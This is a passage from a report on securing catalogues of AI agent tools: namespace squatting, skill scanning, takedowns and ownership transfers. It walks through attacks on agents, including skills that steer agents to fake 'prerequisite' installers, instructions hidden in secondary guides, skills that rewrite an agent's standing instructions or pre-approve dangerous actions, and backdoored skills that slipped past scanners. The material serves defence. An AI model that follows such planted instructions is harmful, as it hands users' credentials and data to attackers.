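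Koi reported the problem to Google on 23 November 2025. Google twice closed the report, saying it would not fix the problem, then accepted it on 26 November. It removed 13 recommendations a month later and marked the problem as fixed on 1 January 2026. Cursor's developers fixed it by 1 December, and Windsurf's developers never replied. The Eclipse Foundation, which had not made the recommendations, checked the remaining names and removed unofficial contributors from them.

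By July a squatter was exploiting a related gap in how these editors import extensions. When a developer moves from Visual Studio Code to one of them and clicks the button to import existing extensions, the editor reads only the extensions' names and downloads whatever Open VSX has under them. Pluto Security, another vendor, found 150 popular extensions that throwaway accounts had republished there under their original names, mostly in a burst that began on 29 June. The originals had over 46 million combined installs on Microsoft's marketplace.

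Open VSX's website warned that the uploader was not a verified publisher of the name, but Pluto found that Cursor, Windsurf and Devin displayed no warning during an import. Another editor, Kiro, asked whether the user trusted the publisher, but it showed the publisher name the squatter had taken instead of the uploader's account. Verification is of little use if the host application does not pass the result on to the person or agent choosing the tool.

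Pluto compared all 150 extensions with the originals and found no malicious payload, though many had a new setting that made them run whenever the editor started. Open VSX has since removed the extensions. It is unclear how many people installed them, because the squatters inflated the download counts. One extension, Wolf, showed 1.5 million downloads after 16 days. Pluto also registered an unused name and recorded 288 downloads in six days, which it counts as 288 machines. The real number is probably lower, because scanners and mirrors also download new extensions. Koi's count may be too high for the same reason.

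These cases weaken one objection to scraping. An unclaimed listing that the operator created leads users to the author's real repository, and a stranger cannot edit it without proving control, whereas an unclaimed name given to the first person who asks can lead users anywhere that person chooses. Open VSX would have had to check licences before copying missing extensions, but its operators could have reserved the names of popular ones. *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* (Guindon, 2026), written for the Eclipse Foundation in January, reports that the catalogue had until then relied mainly on investigating problems after publication.

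### Catalogues that check legal identity

Apple ties every developer in its App Store to a legal person. Membership of its developer programme costs $99 a year. An individual enrols under their legal name, which the store displays as the seller. An organisation must be a legal entity and supply a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier issued by the data firm Dun & Bradstreet. The person enrolling it must have authority to sign contracts on its behalf. Google Play, the main Android store, also verifies its developers.

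Google is now extending the requirement to apps distributed outside its store. According to OpenNET's *C января 2027 года начнётся повсеместное внедрение обязательной верификации разработчиков Android-приложений* (2026), Android developer verification requires a developer to pay $25 and provide a name, address, email, phone number and photo of an identity document. Organisations also need a confirmed website and a D-U-N-S number. The developer then registers each app's name and signing key, so Google can connect an installed app to a person even when the app came from a website.

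The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). So far they cover installs from participating stores on certified devices, the phones and tablets that Google has approved. Google plans to start applying them worldwide in January 2027, first to its own store and those of Samsung, Xiaomi and several other manufacturers, then to every other source of apps over the following months. Users will still be able to install an unregistered app through Google's "advanced flow", which includes a 24-hour wait, according to *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide* (Bonggolto, 2026).

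Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to collect identifying information from traders, meaning people or companies acting in the course of business, if consumers can conclude contracts with them on the platform. Before a trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU, the platform must obtain the trader's name, address, phone number and email, a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, and payment account details. It must also obtain the trade register number, if the trader has one, and a signed commitment to offer only lawful products or services.

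The platform must then make its best efforts to check that these details are reliable and complete, for instance against official databases. It must suspend a trader who does not correct inaccurate or incomplete details. Consumers can see the contact details and register number but not the identity document or bank account. The platform keeps the information for six months after the relationship ends and deletes it, so a person harmed by an abandoned tool may ask for the information too late.

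Apple applied the rule by asking developers who distribute in the EU to declare whether they are traders. In February 2025 it began removing apps from its EU store if their developers had not answered. Most catalogues of agent tools are probably outside Article 30. An index that links to free code on GitHub does not let consumers conclude contracts with the authors, many of whom are hobbyists. Small companies that run platforms are also exempt. A marketplace that sold tool subscriptions to European consumers would come under the rule once it outgrew that exemption.

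### The case for compulsory identity

Google's main argument for developer verification is that an anonymous attacker whose harmful app is removed can open a new account and upload another the same day. Forsythe (2026), writing for Google in *Android developer verification*, says the scheme should stop attackers from "hiding behind anonymity". Google's help page, *Understanding Android developer verification*, compares the scheme to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening.

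The Open VSX squatters show why registration fees and identity checks could matter for agent tools. They used roughly one account for each of 150 extensions, with machine-generated names and stock photos. ClawHub's minimum account age would have delayed them by a week at most. Google's rules would have required about $3,750 in fees and 150 identity documents that passed inspection. Reusing documents would have let the operator link the accounts. A determined attacker could still buy stolen identities, but the attack would no longer be almost free.

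Google's statistical evidence is weaker. Google's *Android developer verification* reports over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources, meaning outside an app store, than on Google Play. But Google also reviews the apps on Play, and people who install apps from links in messages face different risks from people who browse a store, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of knowing the developer's name. Google could provide better evidence by publishing malware rates from before and after September for the four countries where the rules began.

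### Why some developers want to stay anonymous

F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, raised objections that also apply to unclaimed tools. heise's *F-Droid* reports that the catalogue's operators say they cannot register apps on behalf of the volunteers who wrote them, or force those volunteers to register with Google. They predicted that the rule would end the project. The advanced flow makes that less likely, since people can still install unregistered apps after the wait. But when an app's author has gone, nobody is left to show an identity document, so a rule aimed at criminals also restricts harmless abandoned software.

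Other critics worry about developers' safety. An open letter from the campaign Keep Android Open warns of harm to internet freedom activists in countries that criminalise their work, according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) makes a similar point about registering legal names. Keeping names out of public view, as Article 30 does with identity documents, helps protect developers from angry users and stalkers, but not from a government that can order the company to hand the names over. The letter's signatories also raise that concern, as It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* notes.

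The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also argues that central registration would discourage independent work and show Google which apps its rivals are developing and how they distribute them. The same conflict of interest could arise with agent tools, since several companies that back the MCP Registry also make host applications and tools. A nonprofit or a group of competing operators could hold the records instead, but the records would still be an attractive target for thieves and governments.

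For most agent tools, requiring proof of a namespace and labelling unclaimed entries as such seems a better starting point than compulsory identification. It keeps anonymous authors in the catalogue and takes them a few minutes. Deciding which publishers should have to do more is harder. Article 30 applies to traders, which suits paid tools, but the squatted extensions were free and an attacker has no need to charge. Basing the requirement on a tool's access would fit the danger better. A publisher whose tool reads mailboxes or moves money would have to show who they are, while the author of a unit converter would not. The operator would need to find out what each tool can do.

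## Reviewing tools and removing bad ones

Some operators examine every submitted tool to find out what it can do before they let anyone install it. Others run scanners or wait for complaints.

### Four levels of review

npm and PyPI let anyone with an account publish a package, and other people can install it within minutes. The operators and outside security firms scan new packages afterwards, and the operators remove those that prove malicious.

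In their moderation policy, the official MCP Registry's maintainers advise consumers to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and admit that the registry may contain entries they should already have removed. They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not function, but leave up buggy servers, duplicates and servers with security vulnerabilities. An orphaned server with a known vulnerability can therefore stay listed as long as it still runs.

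Operators at the next level use software to examine submissions. Holzbauer and colleagues describe how three skill catalogues do this. ClawHub hosts the skills itself and scans them. SkillsDirectory lists skills from outside repositories and applies more than 50 detection rules. Skills.sh also lists outside repositories and displays the results of several third-party scanners.

Apple, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store check apps with software and human reviewers, who can reject an app for breaking any store rule, including rules on payments or content. Developers wait for approval, and staff also review updates. None of the three guarantees that an approved app is safe.

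Companies that make AI models and host applications also run their own selective directories. GitHub takes listing requests by email. By late 2025, Anthropic required developers applying to its directory to mark each tool as read-only or destructive, link to a privacy policy and supply a test account. OpenAI began accepting outside developers' apps for ChatGPT in December 2025. It asked developers to verify their identity and reserved the right to remove an app without notice. Microsoft checks agents for its Microsoft 365 store against published certification policies. These companies revise their rules often.

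| Level | Who checks what | When | What the operator promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before publication (npm, PyPI, MCP Registry) | Scanners check packages; the Registry's maintainers check only control of the name and package | After publication, except the ownership check | To remove malware that somebody finds; the Registry's maintainers guarantee no moderation |
| Automated scanning (ClawHub) | Scanners and an AI model check files, instructions and requested access | Before publication, since June 2026 | A status and a list of findings |
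| Human review (Apple, Google Play, Chrome Web Store) | Staff and software check behaviour, permissions and store rules | Before publication and at updates | To enforce published rules |
| Curated directory (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, GitHub) | The company checks the tool against its own policy | Before listing | Little; the company keeps the right to refuse or remove |

### What gets past human reviewers

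Human review keeps out many bad products, but some still pass. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found weak vetting, arbitrary names and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Developers could also change the program behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. Remote MCP servers have the same weakness, since a reviewer can test only how a server behaves at the time of review.

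Koc and colleagues also cite research on browser extension stores, where many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones that reviewers had already vetted, and stayed available after they had been found. Comparing each submission with past cases takes little effort, so reviewers seem to have lacked a routine for doing it more than the skill.

Agent tools are also hard to review because plain-language instructions can do the harm, and the worst of them may be outside the submission. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the security firm AIR got a test skill merged into a popular collection, then changed a web page the skill pointed to. Anthropic blocks skills that fail its own scanner, but PromptArmor, another security firm, got backdoored skills past it in a similar way.

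### ClawHub's year of screening

ClawHub's operators went from almost no review to layered automated checks within a year, so the catalogue is the best test so far of what screening achieves. At first, nobody reviewed a skill's security when its author published it, as the malware trackers at OpenSourceMalware complained.

In February 2026 Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as wallet trackers, video summarisers and updaters, and 29 had names that were likely typos of "clawhub". In most of them, the documentation told the user to first install a "prerequisite", which was a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a catalogue that had grown to more than 10,700.

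*MalSkillBench* (2026), which tests skill scanners, includes 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub's public repositories. Two accounts had published 569 of them (81%), and 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite.

OpenClaw first let signed-in users report suspicious skills, as The Hacker News recounts. It then announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files against dozens of antivirus engines. OpenClaw described the procedure for each new skill:

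1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
2. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal and uploads the archive if VirusTotal has no analysis of it.
3. An AI model at VirusTotal reads the whole skill, including its scripts, and summarises what the code does.
4. ClawHub approves skills with a "benign" verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.

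ClawHub also began re-scanning every active skill daily, because antivirus engines later detect malware that they missed at first. OpenClaw warned that the system was "not a silver bullet" and that a skill could use ordinary language to misdirect an agent without matching any virus signature.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that ClawHub was still failing to block between February and May, and found five. Two delivered password stealers for macOS through the same kind of fake prerequisite that Koi had described months earlier, and one of these had passed ClawHub's audit. A third hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process. The fourth posed as a financial adviser but steered users to products that earned its author commission, and the fifth drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme that favoured its operator.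 Neither of these last two needed malware, and a human reader would probably have caught them sooner than a virus scanner.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so five is a minimum and can't be used to estimate a rate. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection against such skills. The most worrying case is the oversized file. Another firm, JFrog, had publicly disclosed it in March, but it had not been removed and users could still download it two months later, in mid-May.

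In June OpenClaw began running the check before publication instead of after, and added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and excessive access. An AI model judged each skill based on the findings of three scanners and the publisher's history. OpenClaw also began giving each skill a "skill card" that lists its publisher, what it can do and what the audit found.

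The audit process had changed again by late November, when OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed three parts: SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and OpenClaw's own risk analysis. VirusTotal is no longer listed, though it may still run in the background. Each skill gets one of four results (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) and a separate risk level for how much power it has, so a harmless publishing tool may show "Review" with medium risk. ClawHub also rejects skills containing compiled Python files, which A.I.G cannot inspect.

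Attackers are still active. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a November count by the security company Acronis. It does not give dates for the skills, so many of the 575 may be from February.

### How rare malicious skills are

| Who judged | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
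| Koi, 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ClawHub's own verdicts, May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

VentureBeat reports the figures from Snyk, a security firm whose reviewers confirmed the automated findings by hand. Eight of Snyk's 76 confirmed cases were still on ClawHub when it published. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers far more skills and also counts only confirmed cases. The audits covered different catalogues and used different tests, so the falling share does not show that screening worked. Koi also audited ClawHub during one attacker's campaign. Outside such campaigns, a share well under 2% seems a fair guess.

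Suppose a catalogue holds 10,000 skills, of which 100 (1%) are malicious, and the operator's scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged skills would be malicious. Ten malicious skills would remain among the 9,415 that passed. At the 0.3% share in ClawHub's May data, the same scanner would flag 27 malicious skills and about 499 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

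Benchmarks can hide this problem. In *MalSkillBench*, 93.2% of the skills that Snyk's scanner flagged were malicious, though it caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills. The published counts imply that about half the test skills were malicious and that the scanner wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. In the illustrative catalogue, it would flag about 29 malicious skills and 200 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct.

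Scanners have produced many doubtful flags in real catalogues. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners had marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They took 2,887 flagged combinations of skill and repository and checked whether the code and documentation around each skill explained its behaviour. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This test can clear a malicious skill that an attacker has placed in a plausible project, so 15 may be too low, but such skills can't explain much of the gap between 15 and 2,887.

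Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared ClawHub's three scanners across 67,453 skills. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills with a final verdict of malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Among skills that ClawHub called suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. If OpenClaw has stopped using VirusTotal in its verdicts, it has dropped the scanner that best matched its malicious verdicts.

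These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. An AI model gave the final verdicts after reading the scanners' findings, and the published data include no human judgements. The model also called 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, relying on the publisher's history and similar evidence.

### Staff, false alarms and absent authors

One person spending half an hour on each of the 585 flagged skills in the illustration would need more than seven weeks to review them all. OpenClaw scans thousands of publishing events a day, and in May ClawHub rated 37.8% of skills suspicious. At that rate and 2,000 events a day, spending half an hour on each suspicious one would take 47 people working full time. OpenClaw is now a non-profit foundation with a full-time team, but few volunteer projects could pay for that many reviewers, which explains why an AI model weighs the evidence.

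Operators can reduce the work of reviewing tools. When two accounts publish 81% of the malicious skills, investigating accounts is much faster than reviewing skills one by one. Checking the surrounding repository, as Holzbauer and colleagues did, automatically clears many false alarms. Reviewers' remaining time is best spent on the tools with the most access.

An operator who skips human review has to choose whether the scanner's mistakes fall on developers or users. Blocking everything the scanner flags would remove 495 honest developers' tools in the illustration. Labelling them keeps the tools available, but users who see warnings on more than a third of a catalogue will learn to ignore them. As a compromise, ClawHub blocks only skills judged malicious and attaches advice to the rest. In May, a Roku remote control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer received a "suspicious" verdict because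 its documentation did not properly disclose some of its control channels. Because the skill was labelled instead of blocked, the maintainer could fix the documentation while people kept using the skill.

Legitimate publishers find some scanner flags hard to avoid. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of research skills, reports that scanners did not rate 16 of the skills safe and raised critical findings against 11. Several scanner rules flag a skill for stealing data when it reads its own access key and calls its own service. The library's maintainers publish the scan results with explanations and offer a way to contest them. They also report one genuine finding, which they fixed, so a publisher who dismisses every alarm could miss a real problem.

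If a scanner wrongly flags an orphaned tool, no maintainer will explain the finding, request a new scan or publish a corrected version, so the false verdict can stand indefinitely. The developer of an unclaimed tool may not even know about the verdict. Users then lose a working tool or learn to override the warning. Operators should therefore require stronger evidence than a scanner's guess before automatically blocking an orphaned tool, even though these tools also deserve more suspicion because nobody will fix them.

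### What a takedown reaches

A takedown reliably stops new installations from the catalogue whose operator carries it out. Other copies can survive in several places.

When the MCP Registry's maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted" and normally leave its description available through the Registry's interface. Keeping the record is sensible because another catalogue may have copied the entry. A marketplace or host can then learn that the maintainers withdrew the server, but only if it checks the Registry.

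Mirrors and caches keep serving files after the originals are gone. Google runs a proxy for the Go programming language that stores copies of published code modules, so that a program builds the same way every time even if an author deletes a module. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) found 2,289 malicious module versions in one campaign. The proxy still served at least 99.4% of those no longer visible on GitHub. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. A block list for the proxy would be a better remedy than switching off the cache, because the permanence that kept the malware available also protects people who depend on abandoned modules.

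Forks, the copies that GitHub users make of each other's repositories, cause similar trouble. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign whose original account was already gone, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories carrying the malware on 26 November, 413 of them forks. Another 20 were real developers' repositories that had been altered with a stolen access token, so deleting them would punish the victims. One malicious skill was still on Skills.sh with three security audits marked "PASS".

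Installed copies are the hardest to reach. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 fake MCP servers on GitHub posed as cryptocurrency exchange tools. They launched a password stealer on Windows before the agent's first tool call, so even a user who carefully checked every call would have noticed too late. Popular skills increase the damage. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of malicious skills, though the number of users is probably much lower.

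Deleting a malicious skill may not end the attack. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains that a skill can write to the files an agent loads as standing instructions, where the agent cannot tell the skill's entries from the user's. A skill can also change the agent's configuration to approve dangerous actions in advance. Unit 42 found that some early ClawHub skills scheduled a recurring job that kept contacting the attacker after the skill was removed. Someone cleaning up after a bad skill has to inspect those files, cancel unfamiliar jobs and change every password the agent could reach.

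### Who can switch off an installed tool

Browser and app store operators can disable or remove software that users have already installed. Google can disable a malicious extension in the Chrome browsers that already have it, and Play Protect, the security service on most Android phones, can disable or remove harmful apps. Apple can revoke the certificate under which a developer's app runs. These companies can do this because they also make the browser or operating system that runs the software.

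npm and PyPI have no such hold on a user's machine. Their operators can withdraw a package, and npm's own program can warn a developer who runs an audit, but neither registry can uninstall what it has delivered. The MCP Registry's maintainers are further removed still, since they never held the code.

For agent tools, the maker of the host application is in the position of the browser maker. Claude Code or Cursor could check its installed servers against a shared list of withdrawn tools and refuse to start any that are listed. OpenClaw makes both the agent program and the catalogue, so it could do this without anyone else's cooperation. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes measures that apply to listings, new releases and accounts. Koi offers a skill called Clawdex that checks installed skills against Koi's own list of malicious ones, but it protects only users who install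 it.

Remote disabling carries two risks. A mistaken takedown stops new users, while a mistaken remote block breaks agents that people already rely on, perhaps in the middle of a payroll run. The company that controls remote blocking could also use it against a competitor's tool. Blocking only tools that a person has confirmed as malicious, and letting deployers override a block after a warning, would address most of the first risk. A blocklist run by several companies would help with the second.

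### Notices and appeals

Publishers on ClawHub get more notice than users do. If ClawHub emails a publisher that a scan has flagged a version as malicious, the publisher can download the stored scan results, correct the skill and upload a new version. Owners who think ClawHub has wrongly flagged a skill can request a new scan, and banned publishers can use an appeal form. Staff can lift a hold once they confirm a false positive.

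ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. An account that crosses a threshold gets an automatic warning, and if it is still above the threshold after a deadline, ClawHub may penalise it automatically. A maintainer who has stopped reading email would miss both the warning and the deadline. A publisher can appeal a removal from the MCP Registry by opening a public GitHub issue that names the server and explains why it does not meet the criteria for removal.

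Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, but only if they have the user's electronic contact details. A catalogue operator who scraped a tool's listing often has no contact details for its author, who was never a user of the catalogue.

OpenClaw's moderation page does not mention notifying people who installed a skill before its removal. They may hear of it from the press or a public agency. *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned the public in February. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* explained how readers could check their own PCs. To warn users directly, an operator would need a record of who installed what, which is sensitive. A host application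 can make this record unnecessary by downloading the list of withdrawn tools and comparing it with the installed tools on the user's own machine.

Users as well as owners should be able to appeal a tool's removal. The people who run an orphaned tool every day are the only ones with a reason to contest its removal, and they can often supply what a reviewer needs, such as the source code they built it from and a record of what it connects to.

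## Approved tools that change owner or behaviour

Suppose a catalogue operator examines invoice-mcp in March, finds nothing wrong and lists it. By June, agents may be running something quite different under the same name. If hosts fetch new releases automatically, each one replaces the approved code. If the developer sells the tool, or someone steals the developer's account, the next release comes from someone else. If the tool runs on a remote server, whoever runs the server can change the tool without publishing a release.

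Browser extensions have the longest record of changing owner or behaviour after approval. They update automatically, they can see much of what a person does on the web, and many are one person's side project.

### The sale of The Great Suspender

The Great Suspender, a free Chrome extension that put inactive tabs to sleep, had about two million users. McConnell (2021), one of the users who looked into the extension, describes the case in *Malware in open-source web extensions*. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, handed over the GitHub repository and the store listing. The announcement mentioned a purchase but did not identify the new maintainer.

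In October the new owner published a release that did not match the code on GitHub and had no changelog. It loaded a script from an outside domain that imitated Open Web Analytics, a legitimate service. Anyone who opened the script's address directly got a harmless version, so the investigators never learned exactly what the script did to users. They suspected advertising fraud and login theft. According to gHacks, the update also requested more permissions, including one to manipulate all web requests.

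According to CNCF TAG Security's *The Great Suspender* (2021), Microsoft flagged the extension as malware on its Edge browser in November. The owner then published a release without the script, but most existing copies never received it, apparently because the bad release had switched off automatic updates. Google forcibly removed the extension on 4 February 2021, about four months after the bad release, and users lost their suspended tabs.

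About a dozen people had known about the problem since October. They typically uninstalled The Great Suspender, perhaps reported it to Google, and stopped following the discussion, while new GitHub issues pushed the warnings out of sight. McConnell had noticed the release only because the extension, unlike nearly all others, told users about its updates.

Hugo Xu sold Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender to an undisclosed group of developers because he was worn down by keeping ad filters current. The buyers immediately began collecting personal data from Nano Defender's users, who numbered at least 200,000. Overworked maintainers of free software have reason to sell, and a buyer who pays for a free extension needs a way to earn the money back.

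### The stolen account at Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that stops employees from moving company data where it should not go. On 24 December 2024 a Cyberhaven employee fell for a phishing email. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025), the employee authorised a malicious third-party application, which gave the attacker access. The attacker then published a version of the extension that could steal cookies and logged-in sessions for certain websites.

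Cyberhaven's chief executive reports that the malicious code was active from 01:32 UTC on 25 December until 02:50 the next day (Ting, 2024, *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it*). The company's security team detected it after 22 hours and removed the package within another hour, though by the same timeline the code stayed active for about three hours after detection. Cyberhaven notified affected customers at 10:09 on 26 December. Some customers later complained that the warning had gone to spam or to the wrong person.

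SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) gives an early count of the people exposed. In Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025), the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton identified more than 30 other extensions that the attackers may have compromised, with over 2.6 million users in total. DomainTools concluded that the campaign had run for months. Cyberhaven detected the compromise of its own extension within a day because it had a security team working over Christmas, which few extension developers have.

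Cyberhaven also blamed weak controls at the Chrome Web Store. The store emailed notices of new versions to individual account holders, so Cyberhaven now forwards them to its security team. The store also gave Cyberhaven no way to sign its own extension, which would have let customers' machines reject a version that came from a thief.

### What the Chrome Web Store requires when an extension changes hands

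A developer who wants to hand over a Chrome extension asks Google's support staff to move it to another account. Patrick Kettner, who answers developers' questions about extensions, confirmed in December 2024 that selling one breaks no rule. In Morgaut's (2019) thread, *I would like to transfert the ownership of a google extension*, he advised the seller to choose a reputable buyer, partly for their own protection, since some buyers take the extension and never pay.

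In *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions* (CB, 2024), Kettner told another developer that an extension keeps its ID, creation date and any "Featured" badge when it is transferred. A buyer therefore acquires the listing's reputation along with its users. Google has since decided to retire the badge. Bay (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store updates* that ratings will also give more weight to recent reviews, which should make complaints about a new owner show up sooner.

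Chrome does not notify users when an extension changes owner, according to Make Tech Easier. An independent extension called Under New Management alerts them by watching the developer details on store pages, but it can't detect a change that doesn't alter those details. Google's *Share ownership* explains that an owner can invite someone to join the publisher account in a role that lets them upload new packages, without transferring the extension.

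Google's safeguard against false ownership claims can also orphan an extension whose author is willing to maintain it. *URGENT* (Jay, 2026) describes a developer who had lost access to the publishing account and offered the registration receipt as proof of ownership. Google replied that the developer had to recover the account first. According to the developer, tens of thousands of users still had an extension that its author could not update more than 40 days later.

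Microsoft is a little stricter with Edge extensions. Its staff ask both seller and buyer to confirm the transfer, and the process usually takes about three weeks. But the listing shows the old owner's name until the new owner publishes an update, so a careful user would learn of the sale only when the new owner's first code arrived.

Google has shifted more of the duty to developers, who must now tell users if they change how they handle data after installation. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced the rule, and Google began to enforce it on 1 August. Honest buyers of a tool will comply, and the rule may also let Google act against dishonest ones without first proving that the code is malware.

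### When Chrome asks for permission again

According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. This applies regardless of who published the update.

Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that the browser decides whether to prompt the user about an update by comparing the warning messages for the permissions already granted with those for the permissions the new version requests. Some permissions, such as storing data, have no warning message. Others fall under a broader permission the user has already granted, so an extension with access to every Google site can add Google Maps without a prompt.

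Chrome also remembers every permission that a user has granted and not revoked. Suppose version 1 of an extension can read browsing history, version 2 drops that permission and version 3 restores it. Anyone who installed version 1 sees no prompt at version 3. The cleaned-up release of The Great Suspender kept its added permissions, so the owner could have brought the harmful script back without asking users for permission again. A buyer of an extension that already has broad access never needs to request more.

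### The package that copied emails

Postmark, an email delivery company, keeps an official MCP server on GitHub so that agents can send email through its service. In September 2025 a developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark had not published its server on npm and had no part in the package.

Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the tool worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Those emails could include password resets and invoices. An agent using the tool would have noticed nothing, because each email still went out normally.

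The package appears to have been only about two days old when it turned malicious, although Koi presents it as a trusted part of developers' daily work that suddenly went bad. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the bad version, 1.0.16, on 17 September, after fifteen clean versions. Koi's report publicly warned about it eight days later, on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A public malware advisory, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed early the next day.

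Koi estimated that the package was leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in active use. But The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, and mirrors and scanners probably fetched many of its sixteen or more versions, so the number of victims may be far lower.

Checking the developer's identity would not have helped, because the account belonged to a software engineer in Paris who used a real name, had legitimate projects on GitHub and maintained 31 other npm packages. The developer could not have proved control of Postmark's domain, so checking the namespace would have helped more. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying.

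### The cloned Paperclip skills

The family of skills with 1.7 million downloads, mentioned earlier under takedowns, also began clean. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces their history day by day. On 2 July 2026 an attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a lookalike name. The first installs appeared on Skills.sh on 5 July, when the skills were still exact copies of the real ones, so a reviewer who read them that day would have found nothing wrong.

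On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide to seven places in the repository. The guide described downloading and running a program from the attacker's server as the supported way to set up Paperclip. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred agents to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing.

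The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list the same day, with 46,600 installs across six of them. Zenity found them late on 1 August, three weeks after they turned malicious. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. One user may account for many of the 1.7 million installs because the skills refer to one another. Some of the installs also date from early July, before the skills became malicious.

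The attacker was less successful on PyPI. Amazon Inspector and an independent researcher reported one package in under two hours, and the same researcher reported another within an hour. Both packages contained the stealing code itself, which a scanner can recognise, whereas the harmful part of the skills was a few lines of instructions in a secondary document.

### Why a pinned server can still change

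Pinning fixes a tool to one exact version, so it does not update automatically. A deployer who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have run 1.0.16. The security firm Bishop Fox cites this case when it advises organisations to pin community packages and review them again before upgrading.

Pinning a server to an exact release does not always pin the packages it depends on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by James Lagermann at Corelight, a network security company. Over five weeks, a server pinned this way on Lagermann's workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library.

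The cause was uvx, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it with one command. The server's developers had supplied a lock file listing the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency. For this server, uvx instead used the looser list of declared dependencies, so it fetched whatever versions PyPI offered each time it rebuilt the environment. Servers on the workstation made over 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a bad dependency would have had considerable access.

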